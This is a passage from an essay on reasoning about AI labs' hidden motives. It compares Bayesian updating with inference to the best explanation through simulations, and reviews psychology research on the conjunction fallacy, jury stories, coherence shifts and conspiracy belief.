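| Secret government request | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Catch-all | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

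With a bonus of 0.1, the request goes from third place to first.

The example has unequal priors, whereas Douven's simulated reasoners start by treating every hypothesis as equally likely. With equal priors, the hypothesis that fits best is usually also the one a Bayesian thinks most probable, so the bonus just strengthens the favourite. If all four explanations of the launch had started at 0.25, plain Bayes' rule would have made the request the most probable, at 0.47. We therefore can't infer from Douven's results how the bonus performs when the best-fitting motive is rare, which is the case that matters most for hidden motives.

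### A reasoner who is certain to lose money

Van Fraassen's objection to the bonus relied on an argument by the philosopher David Lewis. In it, a bookmaker knows no more about the three-ball urn than the reasoner does. Before the draw, the bookmaker offers to buy a ticket from the reasoner that pays £100 if the urn is mostly violet. The sale goes ahead only if the ball is violet. Given a violet ball, the probability of a mostly violet urn is two-thirds, so the reasoner accepts £67 as a fair price. The bookmaker also makes the same deal with green in place of violet.

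Now a violet ball comes out. With the bonus, the reasoner values the ticket at £72 and buys it back at that price. The reasoner has lost £5, whatever the urn contains. If the ball had been green, the other ticket would have produced the same loss. Lewis proved that a bookmaker can guarantee a loss for anyone who plans to update by a rule other than Bayes'.

Douven thinks the loss may be worth it, just as people pay more to dine out than to cook at home because they get something in return. He also points out that a reasoner can start from a different prior and reach the same probabilities without breaking Bayes' rule. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who defends Bayes' rule, answers that the new prior will conflict with known chances. In the urn example, the reasoner would have to believe that an urn with two violet balls out of three yields a violet ball 72 per cent of the time.

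Nobody knows the chances for AI labs, so Pettigrew's answer has less force there. But giving the secret request a bonus of 0.1 has the same effect as raising its prior from 0.05 to about 0.145. Someone who adds the bonus is in effect claiming that secret requests are nearly three times as common as they had said, and they need evidence from past cases to support that claim.

### Reaching the truth sooner

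Douven thinks people get speed in return. In his best-known simulation, an urn holds ten balls, each violet or green, and there are eleven hypotheses, from no violet balls to ten. (Douven describes the same problem as a coin with eleven possible biases.) A Bayesian and a bonus user both start by giving each hypothesis a probability of 1/11. The computer draws a ball and puts it back 500 times, and both reasoners update after every draw. It repeats this sequence 1,000 times for each possible urn. The best explanation at any point is the urn whose share of violet balls is closest to the share drawn so far, so after 32 violet balls in 99 draws, the bonus goes to the urn with three violet balls.

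Douven recorded when each reasoner first gave the true hypothesis a probability above 0.9, and when that probability rose above 0.9 for good. With a bonus of 0.05, the bonus user was most likely to pass 0.9 at around the 100th draw, whatever the urn contained. The Bayesian usually took much longer. The bonus user was faster on both measures for every urn except those with one ball of the rarer colour, where the difference was not statistically significant.

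Douven himself shows that the bonus often goes to a false hypothesis early on. If the urn holds five balls of each colour, the first ten draws have only about a 25 per cent chance of including exactly five violet balls, so the bonus after the tenth draw goes to a false hypothesis about 75 per cent of the time. By the 1,000th draw such errors are rare. Outsiders who watch a lab usually have closer to ten observations than 1,000.

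Pettigrew doubts that this kind of speed is worth much. The example is someone who ignores the first nine draws, then after the tenth becomes permanently certain that the urn has exactly the mix of colours drawn. If this person ever becomes confident of the truth, it happens at the tenth draw, so by Douven's measure they beat both the Bayesian and the bonus user. Yet if the urn holds five balls of each colour, they settle on the wrong mix three times out of four. Pettigrew adds that someone who always named an urn with one more violet ball than they had seen would do equally well by this measure.

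The bonus rule is much more sensible than either of these. Its average Brier score over the 500 draws was slightly worse than the Bayesian's for most urns, but Douven found no statistically significant difference. Pettigrew's examples show only that the most likely time of arrival is a poor measure, because it leaves out how often a reasoner never arrives.

### Usually closer, sometimes much further off

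In another simulation, with sequences of 1,000 draws, Douven compared the two reasoners' Brier scores after 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 draws. At every stage and for every urn, the bonus user was more likely to have the better score. But the bonus user won by a little and lost by a lot, so on average the Bayesian did better. The three-ball urn shows how both can be true. These are the squared errors after one violet ball, with a bonus of 0.1:

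| The urn is really | How often | Error under Bayes' rule | Error with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly violet | 2/3 | 0.111 | 0.077 |
| Mostly green | 1/3 | 0.444 | 0.522 |
| Average | | 0.222 | 0.225 |

Douven thinks it is reasonable to care about being more accurate most of the time. Pettigrew compares this to taking a drug with three equally likely outcomes: a very small benefit, a small benefit, and complications far worse than the original illness. The drug helps in most cases, but nobody should take it. Similarly, a commentator who always puts a little too much confidence in the best explanation will usually be slightly more accurate than a more cautious rival but sometimes far less accurate, and will look good to readers who only count how often the commentator did better.

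Pettigrew defends Bayes' rule mainly with mathematical results. People who are about to receive evidence and then make a decision will expect, given their own priors, that Bayes' rule will lead them to choose at least as well as any other rule would. They will also expect it to make their probabilities at least as accurate, over a single update or a lifetime of them. Another result is that anyone who pairs a prior with a non-Bayesian rule could have picked a different prior which, paired with Bayes' rule, would have been more accurate in total however the world turned out.

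Douven objects that people care about actual accuracy, while the earlier versions of these results concern expected accuracy, judged from a point of view the reasoner is about to give up. Pettigrew replies that people in pain choose the drug they expect to relieve it best because they care about their actual pain. He concedes that someone with a bad prior can sometimes do better with another rule, though he thinks anyone who knows their prior is bad should change it. Outsiders' priors about the NSA may well be bad, but a bonus for the best explanation would help only if outsiders tended to underrate the motives that fit best.

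### When a bonus helps

Speed matters most when delay is harmful. Douven simulated intensive-care doctors who receive one test result per unit of time and treat a patient once they are 90 per cent sure of a diagnosis. The right treatment lowers the patient's chance of dying, the wrong one raises it, and delay worsens the patient's chances. Each run began with 200 doctors. A quarter were Bayesians, and the rest used one of three kinds of explanatory bonus, with sizes chosen at random. After every 100 patients, the half of the doctors with the better patient survival rates stayed on and were each duplicated.

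In 100 runs of 100 generations each, the Bayesians consistently died out. The most common survivors used the bonus rule described above, with an average bonus of about 0.01. Those with much larger bonuses did badly, and in some runs all users of the rule died out before their average bonus had fallen far enough. In the launch example, a bonus of 0.01 raises the probability of the secret request only from 0.15 to 0.18.

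The doctors' 90 per cent threshold also puts the Bayesians at a disadvantage. Pettigrew makes this complaint about one of Douven's guessing games. If a right guess earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, a Bayesian will guess at any probability above 0.5, so a game that makes them wait for 0.9 stops them from using their probabilities sensibly. Douven defends the medical threshold by citing research in which real doctors decided in roughly this way.

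Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers reported in 2017 that the bonus also helps groups whose members average their opinions with those of like-minded neighbours. Pettigrew replied that averaging is not Bayesian. Suppose two people each draw a violet ball from identical three-ball urns, and each becomes 0.667 confident in the same hypothesis. Their average is still 0.667, but if each works out what the other must have seen, both should move to 0.8. The bonus may have made up for some of the information lost by averaging.

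Davey, reviewing Douven's 2022 book *The Art of Abduction*, finds it unsurprising that the bonus for the best explanation wins in the cases Douven uses to show its strength. He complains that Douven says little about how people outside contrived settings could know in advance whether the bonus suits their case. Douven's simulated doctors find the right size of bonus by treating thousands of patients and learning who survived. Outsiders can't test their guesses about governments' motives this way.

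### Uncertain evidence

Much of what outsiders know about a lab comes from rumours and anonymous sources, so it matters how these rules cope with evidence that may be wrong. Trpin and Pellert, in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations*, put two simulated reasoners in a dimly lit room where a magician flips a coin of unknown bias. One reasoner used a standard extension of Bayes' rule to uncertain evidence, called Jeffrey conditionalization, and the other added a bonus of 0.1. They ran 55,000 simulations of up to 1,500 tosses and recorded the first hypothesis to which each reasoner gave more than 95 per cent probability:

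| First hypothesis to pass 95 per cent | Jeffrey conditionalization | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The true one | 16% | 49% |
| A false one | 24% | 30% |
| None | 60% | 20% |

The bonus user did much better overall, but was right only about 62 per cent of the time when claiming to be more than 95 per cent sure. (The other reasoner was right 40 per cent of the time.)

The dim light in these simulations made the reasoners less sure of what they saw, but it never made heads look like tails. The bonus went to the coin bias that best matched the likelier reading of each toss, and that reading was always correct. A rumour about a government agency can be false, so this result doesn't carry over to reasoning from rumours.

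In *Testing Abductions From Uncertain Evidence*, Dellsén and Trpin run simulations in which observations can be wrong. If an observer is 70 per cent sure that a coin landed heads, there is a 30 per cent chance that it landed tails. The reasoners sort the evidence into certain and uncertain, then infer a conclusion by one of three rules, without calculating probabilities.

Suppose someone hears a thud, finds the bins knocked over, and thinks they may have heard a car door slam. The best explanation is a person if they did hear a car door, and a raccoon if they didn't.

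- **Basic IBE** treats all the evidence alike, so it blames a person.
- **Filtered IBE** ignores uncertain evidence, so it blames a raccoon.
- **Evidentially robust IBE**, which Dellsén had proposed in an earlier paper, accepts only what follows from the best explanation whichever uncertain items one includes. Here that is only that some animal did it, as opposed to the wind.

The robust rule gives vaguer answers, which are easier to get right, so the scoring has to allow for that. A true conclusion earned a fraction of a point equal to the share of false hypotheses it ruled out, and a false conclusion lost a point. For example, if the coin was two-headed and the hypotheses were two-headed, fair and two-tailed, then "two-headed" earned one point, "two-headed or fair" earned half a point, and "fair" lost a point.

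Dellsén and Trpin ran 5,460 simulations of 1,000 rounds each, covering 780 combinations of settings. They varied the number of tosses (10 to 100), the number of possible biases (three, seven or eleven), the level of confidence at which an observation counted as certain, and the rewards and penalties. With ten tosses, seven possible biases and equal rewards and penalties, the robust rule consistently scored highest. Its lead was clearest when observations held with less than about 80 per cent confidence counted as uncertain.

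More tosses improved every rule's average score, but they also made basic IBE's results more erratic, while the robust rule became steadier if it set a strict standard for certainty. With only three possible biases, the two bolder rules often won. They also did at least as well as the robust rule when there were 100 tosses, a correct answer earned ten points and a mistake carried no penalty. The robust rule was far ahead with ten tosses, eleven possible biases, no reward for a correct answer and a ten-point penalty for a mistake. The scoring partly explains that last result, because saying as little as possible is safest when a correct answer earns nothing.

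Guessing a lab's motives is usually more like the hard cases, because there is little evidence, there are many possible motives, and a false accusation does real harm. Suppose a lab postpones a launch, its engineers complain publicly about a shortage of computing power, and an anonymous post mentions a visit from government officials. The post changes the best explanation from the shortage to a secret government request. Under the robust rule, an outsider could conclude only what both explanations imply, for example that the delay was not a publicity stunt.

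### An artificial stock market

De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025), in *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors*, moved from coins to a simulated market in which traders follow four strategies. The task was to work out two unknown features of one strategy from the average and spread of the asset's price. All 289 possible combinations were equally likely at the start. Across 20 scenarios, they compared Bayes' rule with several ways of turning explanatory quality into probabilities.

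The simulations covered ten cases, each scored in two ways, which made 20 scenarios. One explanatory measure came closest to the truth in 15 of them and Bayes' rule in three, but the explanatory measure came last in some of the others. All the methods gave the highest probability to the same hypothesis in each case, and that hypothesis was true in only two of the ten. The methods differed only in how they distributed probability among the hypotheses.

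The winning measure multiplies a hypothesis's likelihood by its posterior, which counts the same evidence twice when the priors are equal. This was less dangerous in the simulation than usual, because the evidence in each case was the outcome that the true hypothesis made most likely, so the reasoners never saw a fluke. De Pretis and colleagues note that neither their tests nor earlier ones of this kind used real-world data.

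### What coins and urns leave out

All these simulations give the reasoner a complete list of hypotheses, and Dellsén and Trpin explicitly set the bad-lot problem aside. Without a complete list, even a perfect Bayesian can go badly wrong. Suppose a reasoner considers only the two hypotheses about the three-ball urn, two-thirds violet and one-third violet, but the urn holds equal numbers of each colour. After 100 draws, there is a 76 per cent chance that the reasoner will be more than 90 per cent sure of one of these false hypotheses. A bonus would not help, because it can only go to a hypothesis on the list.

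Simulated reasoners also know the likelihoods, because they can work them out from the hypothesis, whereas outsiders have to guess them. In the launch example, the likelihood of silence given a secret request was 0.9. Suppose a lab under such a request would often invent a cover story, so that this likelihood is only 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a request falls from 0.15 to 0.09. With a bonus of 0.1, it falls from 0.37 to 0.07, because the safety problem now fits best and gets the bonus, which raises its probability to 0.51. The bonus therefore makes the answer depend much more on a likelihood that outsiders have to guess.

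Nobody in these simulations tries to mislead the reasoner. Dellsén and Trpin's observations can be wrong, but only by chance, whereas a lab chooses which safety tests to publish. Suppose someone draws ten balls, with replacement, from the three-ball urn and shows an observer only three, all violet. An observer who thinks these were the only draws will be 89 per cent sure that the urn is mostly violet, or 94 per cent sure with a bonus of 0.1. But a mostly green urn will produce at least three violet balls in ten draws 70 per cent of the time. An observer who knew that there were ten draws, and that the other person would show three violet balls whenever possible, should be only 59 per cent sure that the urn is mostly violet.

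## Laboratory experiments on how people judge explanations

Douven programmed his simulated reasoners to give the best explanation a bonus. He and Schupbach tested whether people do this naturally. In the basic task, an experimenter drew ten balls, one at a time, from one of two urns. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn explained the balls so far and how probable it was that the balls came from it. In three experiments that Douven and Schupbach published in 2015, the correct probabilities and the explanation ratings together predicted people's stated probabilities better than the correct probabilities alone.

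People seem to let the quality of an explanation affect how strongly they believe it. This does little harm with two equally likely urns, but features such as vivid detail or a neat plot can make an explanation of behaviour more satisfying without making it more probable.

### Added detail

The probability that A and B are both true can't be higher than the probability that B is true:

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B) ≤ P(B)

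People make a conjunction error when they judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found this error even among forecasters. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their answers was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations. Their mean was 0.47 per cent, over three times as high, although the second event is only one of the ways the first could happen.

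These results have a charitable reading. Each forecaster in Istanbul answered only one of the two questions, and those who read about Poland had just learned of a plausible route to a breakdown that the others may not have considered. In that case, the mistake was the 0.14 estimate, which came from a bad lot of scenarios.

People can wrongly judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, even when they see both options side by side. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second. Practising physicians made the same kind of error, ranking an unlikely symptom paired with a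 typical one above the unlikely symptom alone in 91 per cent of direct comparisons. Nearly all of those asked confirmed they had understood that the patient could have other symptoms too.

In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described John P., a meek importer with an old smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. They asked 86 students to rank four possible findings by probability, including that he had killed one of his employees. Another 85 ranked the same list, except that he had now killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". The second claim is narrower, since he might have killed out of revenge or in self-defence. Yet half of the second group ranked the killing above the suggestion that he was a drug addict, compared with 23 per cent of the first group. The researchers had seen the same effect in similar problems. Naming a motive tends to make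 an act seem more probable if the motive explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself, and doesn't come to mind at once.

Many theories about hidden motives fit that description. When outsiders already know what a lab did, a motive can't make the act more probable, but people can still add details to the motive. In the example of the postponed launch, a secret government request had a probability of 0.15. Suppose that 70 per cent of such requests come from the NSA and that half of those concern code-breaking. The probability that the NSA secretly requested the delay because of code-breaking is then 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.05. This theory is only about a third as probable as the one without the added details, although the details make it sound better informed.

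Small changes in wording can prevent many of these errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how many men in a British Columbia health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 *and* had had one.

| How the researchers asked | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| As percentages | 65% |
| As percentages, after estimating the share of men over 55 | 31% |
| As numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
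| As numbers out of 100 men, after estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

As Collins describes in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the conjunction error and several other biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies. In 2001 Kahneman and one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig, tested this together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. Asking about frequencies did not remove the error by itself, but the error disappeared when they also used Hertwig's clearer wording and removed the filler options.

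Tversky and Kahneman wrote that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so 85 per cent is not an estimate of how often people reason this way in ordinary life. Still, commentary about AI labs usually resembles the Linda problem more than the health survey, since it concerns one vivid case and contains no counts. Commentators could instead ask how many of 100 silent postponements would come from a secret request, and how many from a secret request about code-breaking. They would have to guess both numbers, but they would be unlikely to make the second larger.

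### Stories and verdicts

Jurors have to work out what happened, and often why, from incomplete evidence that arrives in a jumbled order. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that they do this by building a story, which they then match to a verdict. According to Hastie and Pennington's *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (1996), jurors find a story more acceptable if it accounts for more of the evidence and is coherent, meaning consistent, plausible and complete. They are more confident in it if they have no other coherent story. These criteria are close to the explanatory virtues that philosophers describe.

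Jurors usually have to infer the motives that connect the events in a story. A story is less convincing when it attributes many of these connections to coincidence. This rule is more reasonable for judging a murder than for judging an organisation, whose departments often act separately.

The best-known experiment on the story model varied only the order of the evidence. As Hastie (1999) explains in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, mock jurors heard each side's evidence either in the order the events had happened (story order) or in the order witnesses had testified at the original trial. They were most likely to convict when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, and least likely when only the defence's was. The participants were 130 students. According to *Reaching a verdict persuading a jury 3*, a set of student notes on Get Revising, 78 per cent convicted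 in the first case and 31 per cent in the second, and people were also more confident when they had heard story order. The facts were the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from how easily jurors could form a story.

People also misremember evidence to fit their story. In another of the experiments, mock jurors judged whether sentences had appeared in the evidence. They were more likely to "recognise" sentences from the story behind their own verdict than from stories they had rejected. According to OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011), this included sentences that had never been in the evidence.

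Hastie describes two further results that matter for labs accused of something:

- In an unpublished study, 75 per cent of mock jurors convicted when the opening statement had prepared them for the prosecution's story, and 40 per cent when it had prepared them for the defence's.
- A weak defence may be worse than none. Hastie's mock jurors convicted in 48 to 54 per cent of cases after a weak defence story and in 42 to 45 per cent after no story. That difference could have been chance, but Hastie (2008), in *What's the story?*, cites a 2002 study by Craig McKenzie and two colleagues that found the same effect.

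A vague press statement might therefore leave a lab looking guiltier than silence would, though nobody in these experiments was judging a press statement.

The story model also predicts how people treat weak sources. In Hastie and Pennington's *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, jurors give too much weight to how consistent and plausible a story is, and too little to how credible the witnesses are. Four judges in a small pilot study also built stories, but they spent much more time on credibility. Readers make the same mistake as the jurors when they believe an anonymous post because it fills a gap in their explanation.

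Bornstein and Greene argue in *Jury Decision Making* that juries generally weigh evidence well, and these experiments don't show that juries are usually wrong. Presentation order and storytelling probably matter most when the evidence is close to balanced, as experimenters try to make it. Evidence about the motives of AI labs is often close to balanced too.

### Reinterpreting the evidence

The story-order experiment changed people's verdicts without changing the evidence. Dan Simon, Keith Holyoak and their colleagues found that people also change their view of the evidence as they approach a verdict, which psychologists call a coherence shift. In a 1999 study by Holyoak and Simon, students judged a company's lawsuit against an investor who had posted a damaging message about the company on an electronic bulletin board. Before reading the case, the students gave their opinions on the points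 in dispute, such as whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. These opinions were largely unrelated. By the time the students reached a verdict, their opinions had shifted so that nearly all supported it.

In 2004 Simon, Chadwick Snow and Stephen Read reported that changing one piece of evidence in a case also changed how people rated the other pieces. Under Bayes' rule, a new fact can change the probability of guilt, and sometimes the credibility of a witness who contradicts it. But people can't rate the evidence as stronger because of their conclusion and then count that added strength as further support for the conclusion.

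Suppose a lab delays a launch and a senior safety researcher resigns in the same month. Suppose also that each event is twice as probable if the lab is frightened of its model as if it isn't, and that the two events are otherwise unrelated. Someone who starts at even odds that the lab is frightened should end at 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. But someone who has begun to suspect fear may reconsider both events and decide that each is three times as probable if the lab is frightened. That raises the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9, without any new evidence. People can reinterpret evidence this way most easily when it is ambiguous, as a company's statements about itself often are.

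### Explanations left off the list

Van Fraassen's bad-lot argument is about hypotheses that nobody has listed. In an experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested how well people allow for such hypotheses. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start, and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 failures came from each branch. One group saw six main branches and a seventh called "All Other Problems". Other groups saw only three of the six, plus "All Other Problems".

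The students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 per cent of failures to "other". One of the shortened trees left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, so "other" should have risen to 46.8 per cent to cover them. It only doubled, and the students who saw this tree attributed most of the missing failures to the three branches they could see. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the omissions.

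The students might reasonably have assumed that a researcher's diagram would include the main causes. That assumption is a weaker excuse for the mechanics, who knew about ignition systems and still did little better.

A headline that asks whether a lab's caution is genuine concern or safety theatre is a shortened tree, because it leaves out other explanations. In the postponed launch example, suppose a reader hears only about a safety problem, a secret request and "something else". "Something else" should now include the engineering delay, so its probability should be 0.54. If the reader only doubles its original probability of 0.14, as the students did, and divides the rest between the other two explanations in their original proportions, the probability of the secret request rises from 0.15 to 0.24.

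People's priors have a similar weakness, because people tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Slovic and colleagues report that two American newspapers published about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates of how often each cause of death occurs correlated at about 0.7 with the number of such deaths reported in the papers. Slovic and colleagues point out that the influence could run in either direction. Still, secret deals usually get more news coverage than ordinary engineering delays, so readers are likely to overestimate how often secret deals explain a delay.

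### Simplicity and scope

In 2007 the psychologist Tania Lombrozo published four experiments in which people diagnosed aliens that had two symptoms. Either one disease could have caused both symptoms, or two diseases could have caused one each. People preferred the single disease, and when Lombrozo told them how common the diseases were, they needed disproportionately strong evidence before they would choose two. Some of those who chose the single disease when it was improbable later overestimated how common it was. But most people dropped the preference when the probabilities clearly favoured two diseases.

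For aliens and patients, one cause is often more probable than two. Counting causes works less well for institutions, because a secret that dozens of employees must keep still counts as one cause, while a chip shortage and a late test result count as two.

Sangeet Khemlani, Abigail Sussman and Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2011 that people prefer explanations that predict fewer things nobody has observed. Suppose one disease causes only a rash, and another causes a rash and a change in the blood. A patient has a rash but has not had a blood test. If the diseases are equally common and always cause their symptoms, they are equally probable. People tend to favour the first, as though a blood test had come back negative. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give an everyday example in *From Probability to Consilience* (2020). People tend to think Lois painted her nails in the shower because she feared spilling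 polish on her antique rug, rather than because she is obsessive-compulsive, which would imply many other habits that nobody has seen.

Before VandeHei's report on the NSA, someone biased towards explanations with narrow scope would have found a one-off request to a single lab a better explanation than an arrangement with several labs. This bias pushes people away from sweeping theories of hidden motives, while the preference for simple causes can push them towards such theories. So the experiments don't show that people generally overrate hidden motives. Whether people are more likely to overrate or underrate them depends on the rival explanations.

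### The Bayesian defence

Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that people's explanatory preferences are the parts of a Bayesian calculation. For two facts, x and y, the logarithm of the likelihood splits into three terms:

log P(x, y | H) = log P(x | H) + log P(y | H) + log [P(x, y | H) / (P(x | H) × P(y | H))]

Wojtowicz and DeDeo distinguish how well a hypothesis predicts each fact separately, which they call descriptiveness, from how well it predicts that the facts will occur together, which they call co-explanation. They treat simplicity as part of the prior. People respond to co-explanation. In an experiment that Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite, participants studied patients with a fictitious disease and then judged new patients. They considered both whether each symptom was typical and whether the symptoms went together as they had in the earlier patients.

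People can misjudge an explanation by giving too little weight to its prior probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs postpone launches in the same month. If the delays are unrelated, each has a probability of 0.2, so the probability of both is 0.04. If the government has asked both labs to delay, each delay has a probability of 0.5, but the probability of both is 0.45 because the labs tend to respond together. If the prior probability is 0.05 for a joint request and 0.95 for unrelated problems, the posterior probability of a joint request is 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.038), or 0.37. Someone who ignores the priors gets 0.92. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that conspiracy theorists may make roughly this mistake by overrating co-explanation relative to simplicity.

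This is a good reason not to dismiss explanatory preferences as mere bias, since each tracks something that matters. But it doesn't show that people weight these preferences correctly. With different weights, the framework can describe a good reasoner and a conspiracy theorist equally well.

### Explaining a different outcome

Explaining why a claim might be true also makes people more confident in it. Derek Koehler reviewed the experiments in 1991 and concluded that people who explain or imagine a possibility temporarily treat it as true and interpret the evidence accordingly. Writing a long article on why a lab must have received a secret request may therefore convince the writer that it did, even if the article contains no new evidence.

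People are often too confident to begin with. Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 per cent of the time, and at a million to 1 or more they were right 90 per cent.

The standard laboratory remedy for bias is to ask people to consider the opposite. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston reported in 1984 that this reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In three experiments published in 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman asked some people to explain one possible outcome of an event and others to explain two. Explaining a second outcome reduced bias even when it wasn't the opposite of the first, as long as it was plausible.

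Hirt and Markman's version is more useful than the original for judging motives. A commentator who suspects that a secret request explains a silence can write out, in the same detail, how an engineering problem would have led to it, instead of only denying that there was a request.

Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable. They found the task hard and apparently took this to mean that there were few alternatives. Considering two or three serious rival explanations may therefore help more than listing many.

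### Corporations and police forces

Most of these experiments are about a single person, patient or car. Hastie and his colleagues came closer to the case of AI labs when they gave citizens from the Denver area four lawsuits against large corporations, based on real cases. The lawsuits involved a boat manufacturer that had run an inadequate recall, a shopping mall that had too few guards, a remodelled ship that had sunk with 39 seamen aboard, and an employer that had refused maintenance pay to an injured seaman.

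In a follow-up study, 20 students thought aloud while they decided whether the company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a story. The links in these stories were usually motives, most often "corporate greed" among students who found the company liable. The case materials contained no explicit evidence of ill will or spite, so students who considered malice had to infer it.

This is the most direct evidence here that people explain what institutions do by supplying a motive. But the study didn't compare the companies with an individual who had done the same thing, so people may suspect any defendant who cuts corners of greed. The researchers also couldn't check whether the companies really had been greedy. Twelve of the students considered whether the company had caused the harm, and seven of those asked whether the harm would have happened anyway, which is also a sensible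 way to test whether a motive mattered.

Past experience of an institution also affects which stories people find plausible. In O.J. Simpson's murder trial, the defence suggested that a racist detective had planted evidence. Hastie and Pennington think many African Americans found this more plausible than white Americans did because they, or people close to them, had had bad experiences with the police. They proposed this after the event and call it speculative. If they are right, the two groups differed more in their priors than in their reasoning. The same would be true of two readers of AI news if one started from the example of Asilomar and the other from Boeing.

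Laboratory results may also apply imperfectly to institutions because a story normally has a protagonist with a goal. That suits a defendant better than an AI lab whose managers disagree about whether to release a model. To make the lab a character, people have to treat it as having a single mind, and they already tend to see ambiguous events as intended. Jurors also hear both sides and watch lawyers cross-examine witnesses, whereas people who read about a lab's silence usually get only one side's story.

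## Studies of conspiracy belief and of real conspiracies

A theory about a lab's hidden motive often has the same form as a conspiracy theory. The philosopher Brian Keeley defined a conspiracy theory as an explanation of an event by the secret actions of a fairly small group, but he was mainly interested in a narrower class that he called unwarranted. Cassam (2023), in *Conspiracy Theories*, lists the features of this class. These theories contradict an official account, assume that the plotters mean harm, tie together events that seem unrelated, assume a well-guarded secret, and rely on stray facts that the official account doesn't explain.

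In August 2026, a guess that the NSA was secretly asking AI labs to hold back would have had several of these features. It would have tied together the behaviour of separate companies and assumed a well-guarded secret. VandeHei's report later showed that the guess was right. The rumour of a secret AI breakthrough at OpenAI had a similar form. The form of such theories isn't enough to settle whether they are true, since the accepted account of the 11 September attacks also describes a small group plotting in secret.

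Hidden motives must also be more common than conspiracies. A conspiracy, in the usual sense, is a secret plan by several people to do something illegal or harmful. A lab that cites safety as its reason for a delay but is also glad to save money has a hidden motive without any such plan.

Sometimes people suspect a conspiracy long before anyone can prove it. In the 1960s, American activists suspected that the government was infiltrating their movements. Imhoff and Bertlich (2024), in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, describe how a group calling itself the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI later stole files from an FBI field office and gave them to the press. The files revealed COINTELPRO, a programme to undermine and discredit political activists.

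### Seeing intentions in ambiguous events

Intentionality bias is a tendency to see ambiguous events as intended. The psychologist Evelyn Rosset proposed in 2008 that people initially assume every action is deliberate and need mental effort to recognise an accident. Brotherton and French (2015), in *Intention Seekers*, tested whether people with more of this bias also believe more conspiracy theories. They gave students 12 ambiguous sentences, such as "She kicked the dog". The students described the scene that came to mind, then marked whether the person had acted on purpose. They also rated 15 general conspiracy claims, such as that somebody is suppressing new technology that would harm existing industries.

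| Study | Students | Predictor of conspiracy belief | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | Attributing human qualities to animals and objects | r = .39 |
| 2 | 86 | Reading ambiguous sentences as intended | r = .22 |
| 3 | 86 | Attributing human qualities | β = .62 |
| 3 | 86 | Reading ambiguous sentences as intended | β = .19 |

The correlation r ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. An r of .22 accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in conspiracy belief. β is a similar measure for several predictors considered together. The two tendencies in the third study were unrelated to each other, although Brotherton and French had expected one to explain the other.

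These results show only that the tendencies are correlated. Brotherton and French point out that people who already believe in conspiracies may come to see intentions everywhere. Nearly all the students were studying psychology, and none of them judged a company or a government.

The evidence for the bias itself is mixed. Brotherton and French mention a failed attempt to replicate Rosset's experiments. *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias* (Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore, 2024) reports two experiments, with 42 and 323 people, in which participants watched a video of a finger going down on a key. The experimenters told them that either the person had pressed the key or a mechanism had pulled the finger down. It was always the mechanism, but in both experiments people called the movement intentional about 60 per cent of the time. On Rosset's theory, they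 should have done so more often while memorising a string of digits, because they had less mental effort to spare, but they didn't.

Monroe, Reeder and James (2015), in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, found in five studies that people judged concrete, low-level behaviour to be intentional regardless of what they learned about the person's state of mind. They contrast this with judgements about more abstract behaviour. A lab postponing a launch is abstract in this sense, so the bias may affect judgements about labs less than judgements about a physical act such as a kick.

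Labs and governments also do most things on purpose, so when one postpones a launch, the question is why. The bias is more likely to mislead people about coincidences. OpenAI certainly meant to announce the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it may not have meant to do so the day before AI executives were due in Washington.

### Jumping to conclusions

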